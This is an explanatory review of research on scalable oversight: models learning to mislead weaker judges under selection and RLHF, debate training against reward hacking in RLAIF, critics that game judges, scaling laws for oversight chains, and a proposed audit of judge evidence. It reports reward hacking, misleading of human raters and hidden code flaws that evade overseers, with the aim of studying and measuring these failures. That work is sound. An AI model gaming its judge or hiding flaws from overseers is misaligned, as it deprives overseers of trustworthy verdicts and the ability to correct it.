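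In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found that about 3 bits of selection pressure against a weaker judge lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs to solve 28 problems, and the researchers selected among them using scores from the weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B. When they took the best of 20 attempts instead of a single attempt, the judge approved more of the chosen programs, but fewer were correct. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Showing the judge a critique of each program removed the decline in correctness, and choosing the most damaging critiques made no detectable further difference.

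Reinforcement learning can go further than this kind of selection. It can train a model to often give answers that the original model would almost never have written, and a habit that fools the judge on one question may also fool it on many others.

### Human judges before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how people judged the output of two small models of the time before and after feedback training. Thirty-five people judged answers about QuALITY stories, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. For the stories, the researchers trained against two reward models, one built for this task and one built from general chatbot preferences.

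| Task and reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. By the symmetric formula, the information in a verdict on a program fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits. On the stories, judges did worse than chance after training with the task-specific reward. Judges also gave confidence ratings, but the payment scheme discouraged them from reporting 50%, so the ratings cannot be used to calculate how much evidence they gained.

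It is less clear that ordinary feedback training caused the change. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR machine-learning conference. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the story at all. When they fixed these problems for the general reward and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings.

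The error rates still describe how people judged those models' answers. But on most story questions, the model could not learn the right answer, so it could raise its reward only by becoming more convincing. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training in 2024, though it may be a better one to training on questions too hard for the model, where the selection arithmetic also predicts the worst results.

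Other researchers have found that approval can diverge from truth. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), feedback training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured also became more common. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a model's verdicts on its own answers, made without a reference answer, also fail to track correctness when developers use those verdicts for training.

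### Training with a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of whether debate slows this loss. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human rater. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

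In the single-player baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. In debate, the same model also played a critic, who read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. A third condition rewarded the model for matching the correct answers. In the other two, the researchers used those answers only to measure the results.

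| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, or 45%, which the researchers call the performance gap recovered. The baseline here is a model already trained with the same judge, unlike in the OpenAI study of weak supervisors, so the gap is harder to recover. The percentage is sensitive to small errors because the gap is narrow. If the true score for training on correct answers were one point higher, debate would have recovered 37% of the gap, and if it were one point lower, 57%. That score comes from a single training run, compared with three for the baseline and four for debate.

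With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more training steps. This matters more than the extra two points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for an uninformative one and negative for one that is wrong more often than chance would predict. In the baseline, the coefficient fell steadily. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

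Reward hacking happened faster with a smaller training set. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, a model may need far less information to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses than to learn mathematics.

### A weaker judge and one more turn

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner, and a single critique protected the judge less. Adding a rebuttal, in which the solution's author answered the critic, raised accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with one critique. The rebuttal did not improve the normal judge's accuracy.

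Elasky and colleagues found that a full debate added nothing to one critique, but they tested fixed models and left open whether later turns might help in training. Later turns apparently can help when the judge is weak. The weakened judge with a rebuttal started from a lower correlation than the normal judge with one critique, but its correlation declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more than the starting level for keeping accuracy high. A protocol that supplies slightly fewer bits on a fixed test could therefore be better for training.

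The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but this may have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed without such limits. They suspect that strong optimization will eventually find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

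They worry less about a dishonest critic than one might expect, because after training developers would discard the critic and keep only the model's first answer. The critic's job is to look for any weakness in that answer, much as a lawyer does with the other side's case. This makes sense if the aim is a better model, but an overseer who wants to rely on the verdict itself has more reason to worry.

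Another experiment shows how much evidence can be lost between critic and judge. The researchers trained the critic with correct answers and kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it had trouble convincing the judge.

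### When accuracy rises and verdicts get worse

Another team ran a similar experiment earlier in 2026 with different results. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on school competition mathematics with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Debate again produced more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. However, the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, debate no longer improved accuracy over training with the judge alone, and the judge still came to reject more correct solutions.

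Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). That team showed results from only one random seed and worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. The evidence is therefore early, but it raises the question of how training can improve the answers while the judge gets worse.

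For training, the reward only has to favor right answers over wrong ones. In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which supplies 0.53 bits per verdict when the two are equally common. After the critic learns to exploit the judge, the judge accepts only 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The information falls to 0.03 bits per verdict, but a right answer is still ten times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward. Training can therefore still push the model toward right answers, though the signal is much weaker and more training may be needed. Anyone who used this judge to check finished work would reject 90% of the right answers.

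Neither experiment used the prover–estimator protocol, which is meant to prevent a debater from winning with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested that protocol using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Their models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator, even though the researchers had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

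### When the system outgrows the judge

In these training experiments, the judge stayed the same while the model improved, so the capability gap widened. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes with that gap. They treated it as a game between an overseer and an adversary and gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. The chance that the overseer succeeds is

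1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits on the log-odds scale, so each bit corresponds to about 120 points.

The researchers then compared skill in each role with general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They modeled the relationship as a straight line with a flat section at each end. The flat sections represent systems too weak to play the game at all and systems that already play as well as possible. If the overseer's line is steeper than the adversary's, general progress in AI favors oversight.

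Debate looked promising because more capable judges were better at finding the truth, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets and mostly absent on the fourth. When models had to hide flaws in code, the adversary's performance rose more steeply with capability. Stronger models produced more programs with a working hidden flaw, but the flaws were no harder for the overseer to spot.

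At a 400-point gap in general ability, the fitted lines put debate's success rate at 51.7%. A coin toss would be right half the time, so a verdict carries less than a thousandth of a bit by the symmetric formula. The rates for the other three games are between 9.4% and 13.5%, but they are not comparable with debate's because an overseer playing at random would almost never win those games.

These rates already assume the best possible chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the success rates multiply. Suppose the adversary is 800 points ahead in general ability, skill rises one point for each point of ability in both roles, and an overseer facing an equally able adversary has a 400-point advantage. The formula then gives these results:

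| Steps in the chain | Size of each step (points) | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, though the chain still fails two times in three. If the overseer had no advantage against an equally able adversary, a single step would be best and would succeed 1% of the time, so adding steps can help only when the overseer already has an advantage.

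Real chains could also do worse than the multiplication suggests. A model that passes a check because of an undetected fault becomes the overseer at the next step. The researchers acknowledge that errors may depend on one another in this way, and they tested only single steps.

The fits support only a short extrapolation. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap assume that the fitted lines continue unchanged. The debates used 20 questions from each dataset. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4o, is far behind those of late 2026. Arena ratings also depend on what people like, so training a model to please raters could raise its rating without making it more capable.

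The study can show which role improved faster with ability in each game, over the range of models tested, but not the probability that people will successfully oversee a superhuman system. The researchers prompted the adversaries to deceive instead of training them to, so the ratings do not include the effect of training against a particular overseer.

### Measuring the loss while it happens

Developers could measure how much evidence a judge loses during training by auditing it at regular intervals. They would set aside questions with known answers and never train on them. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the current model would write new answers to these questions, and the judge would evaluate them under the same protocol as in training. Reusing the model's old answers could hide the loss, since the judge may still evaluate those as well as before.

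Let t be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones. The information in a verdict, when right and wrong answers are equally common, is

bits per verdict = H((t + f) / 2) − (H(t) + H(f)) / 2

Keeping the mix equal matters because, as a model improves, there is less uncertainty about its answers, so the information in the verdicts can fall even if the judge is as good as before. The weight of an acceptance, log₂(t / f), does not depend on the mix. The table uses invented error rates to show how an audit might look.

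| Checkpoint | Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Weight of an acceptance (bits) | Bits per verdict, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 85% | 15% | 57% | 2.50 | 0.39 |
| Middle | 70% | 92% | 35% | 75% | 1.39 | 0.28 |
| Late | 66% | 96% | 75% | 89% | 0.36 | 0.07 |

A developer who saw only the judge's approval would think training was going well throughout. The bits per verdict are already falling at the middle checkpoint, when the model's accuracy is still higher than at the start, so the audit could give some warning before accuracy declines. The developer should also watch the weight of an acceptance, which turns negative if the judge starts to favor wrong answers.

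An audit of this kind needs more questions than most human studies have used. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers at each checkpoint, the margin of error on the first figure of 0.39 bits would be about 0.09. The fall to 0.07 would be clear, but the fall to 0.28 would be just within the range of chance. Detecting the smaller fall would take about 1,000 answers at each checkpoint. That is practical with a model as the judge, but human judges would need about 170 hours per checkpoint at ten minutes per answer.

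The audit could also track credences. In a set-up like Google DeepMind's, the share of the judge's eight votes could serve as a rough credence. The developers would fit a calibration curve at the first checkpoint and keep using it. If that curve later yielded less evidence than a newly fitted one, the difference would be the evidence lost by keeping the old curve. Developers who only used a curve refitted at each checkpoint would miss this loss, which would affect any overseer working without an answer key.

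The audit questions need to be about as hard as the training questions, which is difficult to arrange when the model can answer questions that nobody else can. Developers also put selection pressure on the audit if they use it to decide which version of the model to keep. Choosing one of 16 checkpoints applies at most 4 bits of selection, but less pressure than that was enough for the best of 16 wrong answers to get past the invented judge more than half the time. A second set of questions, used only once after developers have made all their choices, would give a fairer measurement.
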